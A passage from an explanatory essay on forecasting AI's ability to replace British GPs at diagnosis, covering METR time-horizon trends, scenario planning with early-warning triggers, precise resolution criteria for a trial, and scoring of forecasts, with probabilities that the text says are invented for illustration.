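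The rate may also change. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large part of their budgets. Others expect AI to speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic researchers' estimate that an AI model had made them about four times as productive, but warns that this is probably too high. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that progress there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic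 redacted the most important evidence.

The trend may also be the wrong measure for a doctor's work. By May 2026 the best models' horizon had passed three hours, even when METR required an 80% success rate. A British GP's appointment lasts about ten minutes, so if task length were the obstacle, software would already have replaced GPs. Doctors' objections concern missing information, physical examination and what patients want, and METR's software tasks test none of these. A planner would learn more from the trend in how software performs with real patients, even if it covered only a short period, than from a long trend in programming.

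### What a twenty-year forecast can look like

No one knows enough to make a single forecast for 2046, but a medical school still has to plan. The RAND report recommends using forecasts to construct scenarios. Military planners prepare for events they consider unlikely if those events are plausible and would matter a great deal. RAND also recommends choosing observable triggers in advance that would force planners to think again. One of its examples is AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks.

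Triggers for a medical school should be closer to medicine. The table is an illustration of what the school might write down.

| Scenario for 2046 | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors diagnose, with software's help | In 2031, GPs still do better than software with live patients | Keep the hours for diagnosis and teach students to check software |
| Software diagnoses most patients, while doctors examine and treat them | Software draws level with GPs who haven't seen its answers | Move some hours from diagnosis to examination and discussing treatment |
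| Software does most of a GP's clinical work | Patients do as well over a year with software as with a GP, and regulators allow it to work alone | Reconsider how many GPs to train |

The third sign includes a decision by regulators because the number of GPs depends on adoption as well as capability. If the school had cut its intake as soon as software did well in a test, it would have repeated Geoffrey Hinton's mistake about radiologists.

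RAND advises planners to prepare for several futures rather than argue about precise probabilities. That is good advice for choosing what to prepare for, but scenarios without probabilities can never be proved wrong. The school should give each scenario a rough probability, even if it only distinguishes 10% from 40%, and keep the old figures when it changes them. It could check the early signs every year and review the whole plan every three years. RAND warns that yearly checks would be too slow if AI changed dramatically in the late 2020s, so the school should review the plan at once if a sign appears early.

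### The GPs' question from start to finish

The 2018 survey asked whether technology would ever "fully replace" the average GP at reaching diagnoses. The first step is for several GPs to define "fully replace". They might decide that the software must question patients itself, that it may ask an assistant to take measurements, and that missing serious illness matters more than overall accuracy. The question could then be: "By 30 June 2028, will software working without a clinician diagnose adults who bring a new problem to a British GP at least as well as the average GP?" The forecasters would also answer it for 2033 and 2043.

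The answer is "yes" if a published study meets all these conditions by the date:

- At least 2,000 patients from ordinary practices each see both the software and one of at least 50 GPs, in random order. Nobody leaves out patients because their problems are complicated.
- The GPs don't see the software's diagnoses, and the software doesn't see theirs.
- Three other doctors decide the correct diagnosis after six months. They see neither the software's answers nor the GPs'.
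- The software's first diagnosis is right at least as often as the GPs', allowing a shortfall of two percentage points, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.
- The software misses no more of the illnesses on an agreed list, such as cancer, sepsis and heart attacks.

The random order matters because patients tell their story better the second time. The rules about who sees which answers avoid the main weakness of the Boston study, in which clinicians received AMIE's suggestions before seeing their patients.

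There may be no such study by the date, because trials are expensive. The answer would then default to "no" even if the software could easily have passed, so it would partly depend on research funding. To prevent this, the school appoints two GPs, two AI specialists and a statistician. If no study qualifies, they vote on whether the software would more likely than not have passed. Their judgement is less reliable than a trial, so the school has good reason to help pay for one.

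AI specialists then write a short briefing on the evidence. They might summarise the results for AMIE and Google's AI co-clinician, and point out that both systems are already out of date. Four superforecasters and three AI specialists read the briefing, answer alone, read each other's reasons and answer again. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Forecaster | By mid-2028 | By mid-2033 | By mid-2043 |
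|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster 1 | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| Superforecaster 2 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Superforecaster 3 | 8% | 55% | 85% |
| Superforecaster 4 | 15% | 45% | 70% |
| AI specialist 1 | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| AI specialist 2 | 20% | 90% | 98% |
| AI specialist 3 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| **Median of all seven** | **10%** | **55%** | **85%** |
| Mean | 15% | 56% | 82% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 59% | 87% |

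The choice of people affects the forecast here much more than the method of combining their answers. The three combined results for each date are within five percentage points of each other, but for 2033 the superforecasters' median is 43% and the AI specialists' is 75%. The school should record that gap and each side's reasons next to the combined forecast of 55%.

Forecasters should also check what their figures imply. If software has a 10% chance of passing by 2028 and a 55% chance by 2033, then software that hasn't passed by 2028 has a 50% chance of passing in the next five years (45 of the remaining 90 percentage points). Anyone who finds that too high should lower the figure for 2033 or raise the one for 2028.

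The GPs who defined the task give probabilities too. These don't enter the combined forecast, but the school can use them to find out whether doctors are worse at forecasting. Suppose their medians are 2%, 15% and 40%. The table gives the average Brier score over the three dates, where lower is better, for two possible outcomes.

| Forecast | Software passes in 2031 | Software hasn't passed by mid-2043 |
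|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast (10%, 55%, 85%) | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| GPs (2%, 15%, 40%) | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| "Never" (0% each time) | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50% each time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If software passes in 2031, the school can score the forecasts for all three dates in 2033, because the answer for 2043 will already be known. But all three scores depend on a single event, so the school can't tell from them who forecasts well. It would learn more by asking similar questions about the other five tasks and adding some that resolve within a year or two, such as whether software's score on physical examination will rise from 51% to at least 65% in the next comparison with doctors.

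When forecasters change their minds at a review, the school should score the old forecasts as well as the new ones. Otherwise someone could say 5% for ten years, switch to 95% the month before the trial's results come out and appear to have been right. The school also needs to decide who will look after the question, because several of the people who wrote it will have retired by 2043.
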